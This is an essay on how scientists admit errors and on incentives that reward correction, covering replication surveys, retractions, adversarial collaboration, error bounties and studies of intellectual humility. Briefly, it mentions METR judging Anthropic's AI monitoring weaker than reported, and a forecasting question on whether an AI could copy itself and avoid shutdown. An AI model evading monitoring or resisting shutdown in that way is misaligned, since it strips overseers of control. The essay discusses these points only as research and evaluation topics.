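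METR wrote that examples withheld from the public version of the report led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers can't examine those examples and have to rely on METR's judgement, but they should still think somewhat less of the monitoring than the published report alone would justify.

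## What admitting an error costs, and arrangements that reward it

Anthropic let METR criticise its risk report in public, but a researcher who finds her own mistake usually decides alone whether to tell anyone. Saying publicly that she was wrong, known as wrongness admission, helps other people, who can stop building on the mistake. She has already learned from it, so admitting it may bring her only embarrassment. Whether she speaks up depends partly on how she expects it to affect her reputation, and scientists seem to be too pessimistic about that.

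### What scientists expect their colleagues to think

Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, asked 281 published scientists, mostly psychologists, to imagine a failed replication, in which another laboratory repeated a study twice without getting the same result, published its failure and blogged that the effect was probably not real. Some imagined that the finding was their own and that they were proud of it, while others imagined that it was someone else's. The original scientist then wrote online either "it looks like I was wrong about the effect" or that the effect still seemed real.

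The participants answered 15 questions about the scientist's reputation, such as whether colleagues would suspect dubious methods or avoid working with the scientist. The table shows the average answers on a scale from 1 to 5, with higher numbers meaning a worse reputation.

| Whose finding failed | Scientist admits the error | Scientist does not |
|---|---|---|
| The participant's own (how others would judge) | 2.85 | 2.90 |
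| Someone else's (how the participant would judge) | 2.09 | 2.38 |

On average, participants expected others to judge them 0.63 points more harshly than they judged someone else, a difference of about one standard deviation. Admitting the error improved a scientist's standing with observers by about half a standard deviation, but participants who imagined being that scientist did not expect it to help. If anything, they thought an admission would make colleagues more suspicious of their other work, while observers tended to become less suspicious.

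The wording may explain part of the 0.63 gap. Participants with a failed finding of their own said what "other scientists would" think, while the rest said what "I would" think. If people believe they are fairer than their colleagues, the true judgement is closer to what those with failed findings feared. Many participants also found the survey through Twitter, where supporters of replication may have been overrepresented. Because every version included a failed replication, the experiment shows only that admitting the error was better than denying it, not that the admission undid the damage.

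For *Scientists’ Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016) told 4,786 American adults that "Researcher X" had published an interesting result, and asked them to rate X's ability and ethics. The same people then rated X again for each of eight things that might happen next. The table shows how much four of these changed the ratings, in standard deviations.

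| What happened next | Ability | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Another researcher got the same result | +0.27 | +0.28 |
| X could not repeat the result, and published the failure | +0.26 | +0.44 |
| X could not repeat the result, and dismissed the failure | −0.34 | −0.29 |
| X moved on to other questions without checking | −0.50 | −0.40 |

People rated X's ability as highly when X published the failed replication as when a replication succeeded, and they rated X's ethics higher. When another researcher reported the failure, X's ratings fell if X criticised the replication. They rose if X agreed that the original result might be wrong, or ran a new study to find out why the results differed. People judged X most harshly for never checking the result.

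The 428 students and 313 psychology researchers who took the same survey gave similar answers, though the researchers were more forgiving of scientists who move on. All participants rated several versions of X's conduct in a row, which probably encouraged them to apply their ideals and made their ratings differ more than they would in ordinary life.

Admiration may not help a scientist get a job. Ebersole and colleagues also asked people to compare a scientist whose results are boring but certain with one whose results are exciting but uncertain. Far more researchers considered the one with boring results the better and more ethical scientist, but they thought the one with exciting results was more likely to get a job, keep it and be celebrated. A researcher who spends six months re-examining an old result may therefore win her colleagues' respect but lose a job to someone who spent those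 months on a new result.

Real scientists sometimes respond as the survey's participants would wish. When Etienne LeBel and Lorne Campbell twice failed to replicate a finding by the psychologist Matthew Vess, the journal's editor invited Vess to reply. He declined, writing that he was "certainly dismayed" by the failures but agreed with the decision to publish them, and he called LeBel and Campbell's interpretation fair.

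### What the public thinks

Admitting an error may also do less damage to the public's trust than scientists might fear. In five later experiments, 2,420 Americans read an invented news story about a professor whose finding another team had failed to replicate. They trusted a professor who admitted being wrong more than one who insisted on the result or refused to comment, and they rated the one who admitted it as more expert and more honest.

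This benefit went only to the professor. People who read the admission did not clearly trust science, psychology or medicine more than other readers did. Compared with giving no comment, admitting the error increased support for funding the professor's research in two experiments about a psychologist, but not in one about a medical researcher. In the last experiment, people who read the admission were slightly less willing to support public funding for science than people who read that nobody had contacted the professor, though this single small effect may be due to chance.

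Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer (2021) likewise found, in two studies with 702 people, that researchers who criticised their own work seemed more trustworthy and credible than those who did not. Humility seems to matter even when nobody has made a mistake. Koetke, Schumann and colleagues ran five studies with 2,034 people for *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists*. In one, participants read either that a scientist was not afraid to admit when she did not yet know something or that she was not afraid to assert what she knew. On a 7-point scale, trust averaged 6.43 for the humble scientist, 5.62 for the assertive one, and 6.17 when the article mentioned neither trait. The assertive description therefore lowered trust more than the humble one raised it.

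The fifth study tested statements that scientists could make in practice. In it, 679 people read an interview with a researcher about the benefits of taking a break from social media. Belief in the findings was almost the same when the researcher described changing beliefs and sharing credit (5.32) as in the plain interview (5.39). It fell to 5.02 when the researcher described weaknesses in the methods and to 4.89 when the researcher described weaknesses in the results. Trust in the researcher did not change significantly in any version.

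Readers of the two interviews about weaknesses became less confident in the findings but did not trust the researcher less. Koetke and colleagues say that these interviews backfired, but readers should be less confident in a study's findings when they hear that it has weaknesses. Their lower confidence is a loss for the researcher only if the aim is to be believed as much as possible.

### What happens to real careers

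Nearly all these experiments concern invented scientists, and people may judge a real rival for the same grant more harshly. Retractions, in which a journal formally withdraws a paper because of fraud, plagiarism or an honest mistake, offer evidence about real careers.

In *The Retraction Penalty*, Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013) studied how often other scientists cited the earlier papers of authors with a single retraction. They compared each earlier paper with papers from the same field and year that had almost the same citation history up to the retraction. When the authors had not reported the problem themselves, citations to their earlier papers fell by 6.9% on average, and by 12.5% after five or more years. When the authors had reported it, the researchers found no significant loss. The retracted paper itself lost more than 80% of its citations either way.

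Each earlier paper lost few citations, but the authors had about 26 earlier papers on average. Together these lost about 2.4 citations a year, nearly as many as the 2.9 that the retracted paper lost. Authors who reported their own errors avoided almost half the total citation loss.

Authors who reported their own errors may have avoided it for another reason. Authors who invent data rarely report themselves, so the self-reported cases probably included a larger share of honest mistakes, which other scientists would have forgiven anyway. The finding is still reassuring for someone whose mistake was honest, but only 22% of the 1,423 retractions in the database were self-reported.

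Retraction can also end a career. Memon, Makovi and AlShebli (2023), in *Characterizing the effect of retractions on publishing careers*, followed 14,579 authors whose papers were retracted between 1990 and 2015. Of those who had stopped publishing by 2020, 45.9% stopped in the year of the retraction or the year before it. The share among all the authors is lower, because this figure excludes those who were still publishing.

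Some of these people would have left science anyway. To allow for this, Memon and colleagues paired 2,743 of them with similar authors who had no retraction, and found that those with a retraction still left earlier. The difference was larger when the retraction attracted more attention online, though most attracted none. Authors who had first published no more than three years before the retraction were much more likely to leave than experienced ones, and authors were less likely to leave after a retraction for mistakes than after one for misconduct or plagiarism.

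Authors who continued to publish after a retraction kept and gained more collaborators than their counterparts did, although the collaborators they kept were less senior and less productive. This group excludes authors who stopped publishing, so its members may have been unusually well connected or determined to begin with.

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2018) wrote on his blog that he had corrected four of his published papers, and that two of the errors were serious enough for a retraction. He wrote, "My career's still going ok", and added that any harm the corrections had done would be fair. But Gelman was an established professor. A doctoral student who has two papers and retracts one loses half her publication record. Senior researchers who advise everyone to admit mistakes cheerfully are recommending something that does more harm to their students' careers than to their own.

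### The Loss-of-Confidence Project

In 2016 the psychologist Dana Carney announced that she no longer believed in the effects of "power poses". She and her co-authors had reported that these confident postures made people bolder. Her statement inspired other psychologists to invite colleagues to make similar statements about their own work, a project that *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) describes. They accepted statements only from researchers who had lost confidence in the main result of their own paper because of a problem with its methods or theory, and who took responsibility for the problem. Researchers whose findings had only failed to replicate did not qualify.

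Researchers submitted 13 statements about problems in their own earlier work. Five described errors of method, four described conclusions that did not follow from the data, and seven described p-hacking, which means trying several analyses and reporting the ones that work. Some statements fitted more than one group. Tal Yarkoni now thinks that most conclusions of his 2005 brain-imaging paper were "absurd on their face". Julia Strand had reported that a circle pulsing in time with speech made listening less effortful. While trying to extend the work, she found that a programming error had delayed the timer whenever the circle was absent, and that this had produced the whole effect.

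Richard Lucas's statement gives an example of looking for problems with a study only after a disappointing result. He and his co-author had excluded some participants who seemed to have misunderstood the instructions. He still finds that explanation compelling, but he admits that they would never have looked for misunderstandings if the data had come out as they hoped.

Raphael Silberzahn and Eric Uhlmann benefited from their error. They had reported that Germans with noble-sounding surnames, such as Kaiser, were more often managers. The psychologist Uri Simonsohn reanalysed a larger version of their data and found that they had not properly allowed for how common each name was. With a better comparison, the effect disappeared. The three published the new result together, and the experience led Silberzahn and Uhlmann to start studying how far answers differ when many teams analyse the same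 data.

The project also surveyed 316 researchers, recruited mainly through mailing lists and social media. Of these, 139 (44%) had lost confidence in at least one of their published findings, and another 14% were unsure. Asked about the case for which they felt most responsible, only 17% of the 139, or roughly 24, said their loss of confidence was on the public record. Most of those 24 had announced it in a later paper, a talk or a social media post, which a reader of the original article might never see.

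The survey sample was not representative, and researchers who doubt their own work may have been more eager to respond. But about 12% of respondents (38 people) had cases that met the project's strict conditions, nearly three times the number of statements the project received from the whole of psychology.

The researchers who had kept quiet could give several reasons, as the table shows.

| Reason for not going public | Share who gave it |
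|---|---|
| Not sure enough about the loss of confidence | 68% |
| Unnecessary, since the finding had attracted little attention | 46% |
| Might hurt co-authors' feelings | 33% |
| No suitable place to publish it | 25% |
| Unsure how to communicate it | 25% |
| Worried about how people would see it | 24% |

Scientists reported uncertainty as the most common obstacle to admitting an error. A researcher can get around it with Annie Duke's method of saying how much her confidence has changed. Worry about reputation was the least common obstacle, though scientists may also be reluctant to admit to that worry. If their answers are honest, reassuring them about their reputations would not be enough to get them to admit errors.

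Rohrer and colleagues rewarded the people who had been wrong by making them co-authors of the article. Academics value this reward, and it is hard to abuse because a researcher can earn it only by revealing details that damage her earlier paper. But the reward is a single publication, and few journals offer anything similar.

### Pages that list mistakes

A researcher who has no journal to publish her admission in can post it on her own website. Some writers and organisations, including Turner, keep a public list of their mistakes. GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends where to donate, has kept one for most of its existence. The list includes a 2007 episode in which a founder promoted the organisation online without revealing who he was.

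Keeping a list of past errors earns an author no prize, but it makes each new admission less dramatic and helps her notice patterns. If she sees that four of her last six errors came from trusting a summary instead of reading the study, she knows what to change.

Readers should not judge researchers by the length of their error lists. A researcher who lists ten errors among a thousand claims has a lower known error rate (1%) than one who lists five among a hundred (5%). One who lists none may be very careful or may not be looking. People who read only the original work won't see the list, so the researcher should also correct each mistake there and link the correction to the list.

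### Adversarial collaboration

The arrangements so far apply after someone has made a mistake, whereas an adversarial collaboration begins before anyone knows who is wrong. People who disagree identify exactly where they differ, design a test that would settle the disagreement, and agree beforehand what the result would mean. They then gather the evidence and publish the results jointly, whichever side the results favour. According to *Bioethics and the value of disagreement*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman pioneered the method because he was frustrated by debates in which scholars talked past each other and cited only the evidence that suited them.

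Kahneman used the method on one of his own findings. In 2010 he and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness rose with income only up to about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth, who had collected happiness ratings through a phone app, reported that happiness kept rising well beyond that. Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with Barbara Mellers of the Good Judgment Project as mediator, and published their conclusions in 2023.

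Kahneman and Killingsworth had each been partly wrong. Among roughly the least happy fifth of people, happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then levelled off, while among everyone else it kept rising. Kahneman had generalised from an unhappy minority, partly because his questions could detect misery but hardly distinguished contented people from very happy ones. Killingsworth had assumed the average pattern applied to everybody. Both got a publication from the result, so the arrangement rewarded them both for criticising and for being corrected.

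Opponents who reach agreement can still be wrong, because they may share an assumption. Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers’ conclusions*, call the attempt to resolve the dispute laudable but object to the claim that a larger income relieves unhappy people's suffering up to $100,000. This would follow only if income caused the differences in happiness and people kept roughly the same place in the happiness ranking at every income. But ill health can make people both poorer and less happy, and the least happy people earning $150,000 may have different troubles from the least happy earning $50,000. The collaborators did not test these assumptions because they had not disagreed about them.

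*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports on a much larger collaboration that tested two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, through a network that includes the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with how strongly a system's parts affect one another, and its supporters expect to find it mainly towards the back of the brain. The paper's co-authors include Stanislas Dehaene, a leading supporter of the workspace theory, and Giulio Tononi, who proposed integrated information theory.

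Supporters of the workspace theory and integrated information theory agreed in advance with a neutral team on which results would count as passes and failures. They then recorded the brain activity of 256 people looking at images. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, neither theory's central prediction fully held up. The workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when an image disappeared, but none occurred. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back would stay synchronised while the image was visible, but they did not.

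The workspace theorists could not easily blame the equipment, because it had detected strong responses at the same places in the prefrontal cortex when the images appeared, and responses elsewhere when they vanished. They still published their own interpretation of the data. The neutral team did not declare either theory refuted. It followed the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who thought that a failed prediction weakens a research programme but that scientists should abandon the programme only after it has stopped producing successful new predictions.

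Other researchers reacted more fiercely. When the team announced early results in 2023, some news reports treated integrated information theory as the winner, and that September 124 researchers signed an open letter calling it pseudoscience. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, who supports the theory, took a related defeat more gracefully. In 1998 he had bet the philosopher David Chalmers that scientists would find a clear signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. At the 2023 meeting where the team presented its results, he conceded and gave Chalmers a case of wine. A bet rewards the critic and gives the loser a simple, dignified way to admit defeat.

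The cooperation continued despite all this. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out further joint tests in monkeys and mice, and its co-authors again include supporters of both theories. The collaboration has done more to produce evidence that both sides must answer than to change anyone's mind.

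Adversarial collaboration seems to be bearable for those who take part. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects. Personal conflicts were generally minor, and the scholars valued the quality of the results, but the projects took more work at the start than ordinary ones. Scholars who volunteer to work with an opponent are probably more agreeable than those who refuse, so the method might go less smoothly if funders required it.

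### Debating the risk from AI

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock helped found, has tried similar methods on a question that no experiment can settle yet. In 2022 it ran a tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. The median expert on AI put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Months of debate did little to bring the two groups' forecasts closer.

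The institute then recruited 11 concerned AI experts and 11 sceptics, who were mostly superforecasters. Over eight weeks they read the strongest arguments on each side, discussed them and looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and might change their minds.

| Group | Median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

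The groups moved only slightly towards each other. To go from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The failed test in the 80% example was eight times as likely if the idea was wrong as if it was right, so closing the gap would take more than two such results, all independent. Arguments that both sides had mostly heard before could hardly be that strong.

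One of the best questions the participants found was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would report before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. Most of their disagreement was about what would happen much later, and how far to trust long chains of argument about it. The two groups were much closer on a vaguer question about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would severely harm humanity in that time, for example through a great fall in population or in people's wellbeing.

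In 2025 the institute checked the 2022 tournament's short-term forecasts and found that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and experts 8.6%. Those probabilities get Brier scores of 1.91 and 1.67, where 2 is the worst possible. Across four measures of AI ability, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

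The experts were therefore slightly less wrong about AI. The superforecasters should now expect faster progress, but the result is weaker evidence about catastrophe, because someone can expect AI to become very capable and still expect people to control it. The institute also found that participants with more accurate short-term forecasts did not systematically give higher or lower estimates of the long-term risks.

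The debates did not directly reward critics or the people they corrected. Their main benefit was that both groups recorded forecasts with numbers and dates. A superforecaster who gave 2.3% in 2022 can't now say she always expected rapid progress, and the concerned group will find it just as hard to deny its error if the warnings it expects by 2030 do not appear.

### Paying for mistakes

Software companies pay outsiders who find security flaws. In 2024 the psychologist Malte Elson and his colleagues began a similar programme for research, called ERROR, at the University of Bern, with 250,000 Swiss francs to spend over four years. They choose influential papers and, if the authors agree, pay a specialist to check the data, the code and the reasoning. The specialist receives up to 1,000 francs for the work and up to 2,500 more for finding errors, depending on how serious they are. The authors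 receive 250 francs for cooperating and another 250 if the check finds no errors or only minor ones.

In the first completed check, the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack found only minor errors in a paper by Jan Wessel, a fellow neuroscientist. Both therefore earned money, and readers learned that a motivated expert had looked for serious errors and found none. Ordinary peer review gives them less assurance, because reviewers are unpaid and seldom examine the data or the code.

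ERROR mainly rewards the critic. It also rewards authors for allowing the test, which is better than rewarding them for changing their minds. But it pays a second 250 francs only to authors whose papers turn out to have no serious errors. An author who is 90% sure that her paper has none can expect 475 francs in total, while one who is 30% sure can expect 325. This difference discourages doubtful authors from volunteering, though the fear of public failure discourages them much more. The papers that ERROR checks are therefore probably sounder than those whose authors refuse. Paying the second 250 francs to authors who promptly correct a serious error would reward the people whose cooperation is most valuable.

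The specialist has the opposite temptation, to overstate an error, because a serious one pays more than a minor one. To counter this, ERROR lets the authors reply and has a third person weigh both sides.

GiveWell has also paid for criticism, through a 2022 contest for the best critiques of its estimates of how much good charities do. It received 49 entries and gave two of them $20,000 each. One criticised its analysis of programmes that make water safe to drink, and the other criticised how it handled uncertainty. GiveWell chose the winners itself, as the Alignment Research Center did when it awarded prizes for proposals to solve its diamond problem. A funder that acts as judge can't be forced to reward an objection it fails to understand, but it has a strong reason to reward good ones, because better estimates help it spend its money well.

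The Reddit forum Change My View gives a symbolic prize for changing someone's mind. People post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Anyone whose view changes, even partly, is supposed to award a "delta", the Greek letter mathematicians use for change, to the commenter responsible. The forum displays each commenter's total beside their name. Because the person corrected receives nothing for awarding a delta, nobody has a reason to fake a change of mind to collect deltas. But commenters earn them for persuading, whether or not the new opinion is closer to the truth.

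## Whether open-minded people are more accurate, and whether the attitude can be taught

A Reddit user who awards a delta is reporting her own change of mind, and psychologists who study open-mindedness also rely mostly on self-reports. They ask people how much they agree with a set of statements, then check whether high scorers are more accurate. They have studied two traits this way. Actively open-minded thinking is a tendency to look for evidence against one's favoured view and weigh it fairly. Intellectual humility is a tendency to recognise that one's beliefs may be mistaken.

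### Measuring the attitude

The table gives three statements from a questionnaire on each trait. The seven-statement questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking appears in *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration* (Haran, Ritov and Mellers, 2013). The psychologist Mark Leary and his colleagues published the six-statement questionnaire on humility in 2017.

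| Trait | Statement | Answer that raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Actively open-minded thinking | "People should take into consideration evidence that goes against their beliefs." | Agree |
| Actively open-minded thinking | "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness." | Disagree |
| Actively open-minded thinking | "Intuition is the best guide in making decisions." | Disagree |
| Intellectual humility | "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong." | Agree |
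| Intellectual humility | "I reconsider my opinions when presented with new evidence." | Agree |
| Intellectual humility | "I recognize the value in opinions that are different from my own." | Agree |

All seven statements used to measure actively open-minded thinking are about how people ought to think, and a person can agree with them without thinking that way. Eccles would probably have scored well, since he wrote that a scientist should rejoice when his hypothesis is falsified, yet he opposed Rall's account of the nerve cell for years.

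The statements on humility are about a person's own habits, which she may not know well. Someone who dismisses contrary evidence usually thinks she has good reasons, so she won't remember doing so as a refusal to reconsider. A person may also rate herself lower because she watches herself closely and notices many lapses.

### Open-minded people look longer

Haran and colleagues ran three online experiments to test whether such scores predict accuracy. They also measured grit, need for cognition (how much a person seeks out and enjoys hard thinking), and the tendency to look for the best option rather than a good enough one.

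In the first experiment, 183 Americans saw a scatter of objects, such as 47 balls in four colours, for four seconds. They could look again as often as they liked before saying which kind of object was the most common and giving a range that they were 80% sure contained the total number. People who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking looked more often and were more accurate. Their scores accounted for about 3% of the variation between people in picking the most common kind, and 8% of the variation in how often their ranges contained the total. Most of the advantage came from the extra looks. None of the other three traits predicted accuracy.

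In the second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 220 people to see each scatter two, five or eight times, instead of letting them choose. Those who saw it twice picked the most common kind 61% of the time, and the other two groups about 71%. No trait predicted accuracy, so the open-minded people had not made better use of the same information. But nobody begins with an opinion about how many balls are on a screen, so the experiment could not show whether open-minded people are fairer to evidence against a belief they already hold. That matters more to a researcher with a favourite theory.

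In the third experiment, another 200 people predicted the winners of ten real American football games from an unnamed past season. Before each prediction they could ask for up to ten facts, such as a team's record or its injuries, and they asked for about two on average. Open-minded people again asked for more. This helped them in the six games that the team with the better record won. In the four upsets, people who had asked for more facts did worse, with a correlation of −0.50 between the number of facts and accuracy.

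Haran and colleagues analysed the upsets separately, but a forecaster can't know in advance which games will be upsets. Anyone who backed the team with the better record in all ten games would have got six right. The average participant got 5.65, so learning the records would have helped little that week. Looking for more information improves accuracy only as far as the information predicts the outcome.

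### Open-mindedness in the forecasting tournament

The Good Judgment Project gave the same seven statements to its forecasters. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, compared the answers with the accuracy of 743 people who forecast 199 events over two years. The table shows how strongly several characteristics correlated with forecasting error. A negative number means that people with more of the characteristic tended to make smaller errors.

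| Characteristic | Correlation with error |
|---|---|
| Frequency of updating | −0.49 |
| Working in a team | −0.30 |
| Time spent on a question before forecasting | −0.30 |
| Intelligence | −0.22 |
| Political knowledge | −0.22 |
| Training in probability | −0.17 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | −0.10 |

A correlation of −0.10 is small. If open-mindedness and accuracy both follow a bell curve, the more open-minded of two randomly chosen forecasters will be the more accurate one about 53% of the time. The more intelligent of the two will be the more accurate one about 57% of the time. The organisers assigned people to teams and training at random, so the correlations of teams and training with accuracy reflect real effects, but open-minded people may be more accurate for some other reason, such as being better educated.

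When Mellers and colleagues also accounted for intelligence, political knowledge, training and teams, open-mindedness no longer made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. In a fuller model, its effect was small and barely statistically significant. Scores on a second questionnaire, about how much people want to reach a firm conclusion quickly, were almost unrelated to accuracy.

The tournament may understate the value of open-mindedness, because a short questionnaire measures it poorly. The usual statistical correction for unreliable measurement would raise its correlation from 0.10 to about 0.13, but it would also raise the correlation for the main intelligence test from 0.23 to 0.29, so the gap would remain.

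Selection is a more serious problem. Everyone in the study had volunteered, held a degree, stayed for two years and made at least 30 forecasts. They averaged 5.91 out of 7 for open-mindedness. If few closed-minded people took part, the researchers could not tell how badly such people would have forecast.

The tournament also gives little support to the explanation from the experiments with balls and football. Open-mindedness was barely correlated with how long forecasters spent on a question or how often they updated (0.05 for both). In the later study of updating habits, however, frequent updaters scored higher for open-mindedness. If open-mindedness works by making people gather evidence and return to it, a forecaster's record of doing so is a much better guide than her answers to a questionnaire.

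### The Think Again challenge

In 2021 Good Judgment Inc, a company that sells forecasting services, ran a public challenge with the organisational psychologist Adam Grant to mark the publication of *Think Again*, his book on the value of reconsidering one's opinions. Over seven months, 2,274 people made 20,517 forecasts on 25 questions about politics, the pandemic, the Olympics and other news. Karvetski (2022) analysed the results for the company in *Forecasters Who Think Again Are More Accurate*.

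People who forecast a question only once had an average Brier score of 0.46, while those who forecast it twice averaged 0.33. Some of this gap comes from timing, because people know more when they return to a question later. Karvetski therefore compared forecasts that people made on the same question on the same day. Revised forecasts averaged 0.278, and first forecasts averaged 0.362. The gap was wider among people who had joined the site around the start of the challenge, whose revised forecasts averaged 0.220 and first forecasts 0.367.

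Karvetski concludes that updating improves accuracy even when information and timing are constant, but the comparison holds only the date constant. Someone revising a forecast has usually been following the question, while someone making a first forecast that day may have just discovered it. As in the tournament, careful forecasters may also revise more.

An invented example shows that selection alone could produce the gap. Suppose careful forecasters score 0.25 on every forecast, everyone else scores 0.40, and revising makes no difference to either group. If the careful people make a quarter of the first forecasts and four fifths of the revisions, first forecasts will average 0.36 and revisions 0.28, which are the averages Karvetski found. The newcomers' results make it less likely that experience explains the gap, but they don't rule out carefulness, since newcomers can be careful too.

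Comparing people with themselves avoids this problem. Karvetski examined 1,921 cases where someone revised a forecast within 30 days and found that the revisions were more accurate on average, with the largest improvement when people revised on the same day. Their comments suggest that some had misread the question or made a mistake with the website, some had seen other people's forecasts, and others had done more research. Fixing a mistyped number improves a score, but it isn't a change of mind. The comparison also leaves out people who were satisfied with their first forecast, so it can't show whether revising would have helped them too.

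The company also tested attitudes more directly, with a survey based on four mindsets that Grant describes. People act as preachers when they defend sacred beliefs, as prosecutors when they attack other people's reasoning, as politicians when they seek approval, and as scientists when they test their own ideas and update. The survey had ten multiple-choice questions with an answer for each mindset, and 584 forecasters completed it.

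People who gave a larger share of "scientist" answers tended to have slightly less error (correlation −0.08), but a correlation at least that strong would appear about 6% of the time if the two were unrelated (p = .057). People who gave a larger share of "preacher" answers tended to have slightly more error (correlation 0.12), and chance is an unlikely explanation for that (p = .003). The two findings are not independent, because someone who gives more preacher answers has fewer left to give as a scientist.

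The survey also shows the weakness of self-report. When asked about changing their minds, 95% of people chose the scientist's answer, so that question barely distinguished between them. Only 18% chose it when asked about being criticised. People who endorse rethinking in general may still imagine responding differently to a critic.

The results come from a white paper published by a company that sells forecasting and benefits if people believe that practising it makes them think better. Karvetski does report the weak correlations and calls them small. Everyone who registered also received weekly tips based on Grant's book, so there was no comparison group to test whether the tips helped.

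### Humble people who hold false beliefs

Forecasters know their answers will be scored, but most people who hold a false belief don't expect it to be tested. Gollwitzer, Bao and Oettingen (2024), in *Intellectual humility as a tool to combat false beliefs*, studied 884 Americans who held one. Of these, 495 doubted that vaccines were safe, and 389 thought it at least possible that the 2020 presidential election had been rigged against Donald Trump. Participants filled in three humility questionnaires and rated their belief on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then offered them five short texts that contradicted the belief, all of which they could skip, and asked about the belief again.

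In both studies, people opened nearly 30% more texts for each extra point of humility on a 7-point scale. Those who opened at least one also changed their minds a little, by 1.4 points on vaccines and 5.2 on the election.

Yet humility did not reliably predict how far people changed their minds. The link was in the expected direction in both studies, but it could easily have been chance for vaccines (p = .305) and was not quite significant for the election (p = .068). Gollwitzer and colleagues also estimated how much humility reduced false belief by leading people to read more. The reduction for each extra point of humility was 0.08 points out of 100 in the vaccine study and 0.22 in the election study. Even going from the lowest possible humility score to the highest would therefore lower belief by only about half a point on vaccines and 1.3 points on the election.

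This estimate for vaccines also rests on two rounds of data. The first 179 participants did not show the predicted effect, so the researchers recruited 316 more. They disclosed this and calculated that it raised the risk of a false positive from 5% to slightly over 5%.

About two months later, 198 of the people in the election study answered again. This time the humbler ones had clearly changed their minds more (p = .003), though not because of the texts they had read in the study. Gollwitzer and colleagues suggest that they had paid more attention to the evidence that had emerged since. But the humbler participants had started out more convinced that the election was rigged, by almost 6 points for each extra point of humility, and two months later they believed it about as much as everyone else. Part of their change may also be chance, because people whose first answers are unusually high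 tend to give more moderate ones later.

The sample included only people with a false belief, so it left out anyone whose humility had kept them from acquiring the belief or had already helped them drop it. The study does show that seeking contrary evidence and updating on it are separate steps. Humility had a visible effect on whether people sought the evidence but little effect on whether they changed their minds, at least within one sitting.

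### Teaching humility

Psychologists have usually found it hard to raise general humility. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (Mahjabin and Baten, 2026) reviews earlier attempts and reports that a five-week philosophy course and a week-long philosophy camp for students both failed. Mahjabin and Baten's own trial, which randomly assigned 400 American adults to one of two text conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was more successful.

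Half the participants spent at least 12 minutes discussing humility with the model. In the first four minutes they explained the idea in their own words, in the next four they applied it to situations, and in the last four they made up examples. The model gave short, friendly replies and ended each with one question that built on the participant's answer. The other half talked for a similar time about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs.

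The first group's humility scores rose by 0.26 points on the 7-point scale and the second group's by 0.07. The difference of 0.19 was the same two weeks later. About 14.5% of the first group improved by more than the questionnaire's margin of error, compared with 4.5% of the second.

Mahjabin and Baten did not measure accuracy. They gave participants no forecasts, quizzes or contrary evidence, only the same six statements about humility. The model had just taught people to know their limits, be open to opposing views and revise their beliefs, which are the three things the statements cover. Participants may have become humbler or may only have learned which answers a humble person gives. The effect lasted two weeks, but that does not settle the question, since people can remember a lesson that long.

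The researchers defend the questionnaire by arguing that behaviour is also hard to interpret. Someone who responds politely to disagreement may be humble or may just dislike conflict, and someone who looks for more information may be anxious. This is a good reason to doubt any single behaviour as a measure of humility, but a weaker reason to leave out accuracy, which researchers can score without deciding what caused it.

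Even if the whole gain was real, it would probably do little for accuracy. Mahjabin and Baten call the effect moderate, at 0.46 standard deviations, but those are standard deviations of the change in people's scores during the trial. Measured against the ordinary differences between people, the gain is about 0.25 standard deviations. In the tournament, open-mindedness had a correlation of 0.10 with accuracy. If humility had the same correlation, and the link were entirely causal, the conversation would improve accuracy by about 0.025 standard deviations, enough to move an average forecaster past about 1% of her peers. Researchers would need about 25,000 people in each group to detect so small a gain reliably. The tournament's training improved accuracy by roughly a third of a standard deviation.

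An even simpler method is to show people how little they know. Ruzzante, Nuti Budini Gattai and colleagues (2025), in *Can reasoning make you humble?*, gave people true-or-false tests on topics such as climate change and measured their humility before and afterwards. The whole exercise took less than five minutes. Among 260 volunteers, average humility rose from 4.10 to 4.18 on a 5-point scale. Among 828 Italians, it rose from 71.1 to 72.2 out of 100.

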